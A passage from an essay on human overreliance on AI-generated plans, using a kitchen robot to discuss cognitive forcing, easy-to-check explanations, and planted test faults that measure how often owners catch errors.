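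Automatic repair could make the problem worse. VerifyLLM and the judge-and-planner loop rewrite the plan before anyone sees it, and Chen and colleagues suspected that people read revised plans less critically. A display could state what the software checked, for example "order of steps checked, objects not checked", so that the owner knows to look at the objects on the counter. This seems sensible but needs testing, because Skitka's students ignored the word "Verify".

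### Making people check

One remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Psychologists call such designs *cognitive forcing* because they interrupt the habit of simply agreeing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people, who chose ingredients with help from a simulated AI. Some decided first and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

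These designs reduced overreliance, meaning agreement with wrong suggestions, compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

The later vehicle experiments are less encouraging, although they tested somewhat different designs. Students who could open the full explanation on request were no better at rejecting bad advice, and removing the recommendation didn't improve decisions.

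With the kitchen robot, the person could decide first by tapping the right mug before the robot shows its mask. That takes a second or two, and the robot could compare the tap with its own choice. Writing out a plan before seeing the robot's would be too much work for such a small job.

Another remedy is to make checking easier than doing the task. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, but not when the maze was easy. Larger rewards for correct answers also affected how much people relied on the AI.

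This helps to explain why the bar graphs in the vehicle experiments improved detection so little, since people still had to compare them with a map. A mask is already quick to check. The ordering fault might be easier to catch from a picture of the gripper holding the mug in front of the closed fridge than from four lines of text.

When real faults are rare, planted test faults give the reviewer more to find. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people miss targets more often when they are rare. In their laboratory search task, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

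A robot could test its owner by occasionally showing a mask over the wrong mug, or leaving a detected jar off its object list, and refusing to move if the owner approved. This would measure how often the owner catches mistakes, which an ordinary approval log can't do. If an owner reviews 20 plans a day and one in 50 is a test, they will see 40 tests in 100 days. If they catch 24, their detection rate is about 60%, give or take 15 percentage points.

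Tests would annoy some owners, and an owner who expects them might dismiss a real fault as another test. The tests also can't include an object that the robot has never detected. To test for that, somebody would have to put a jar that the robot can't detect on the counter.
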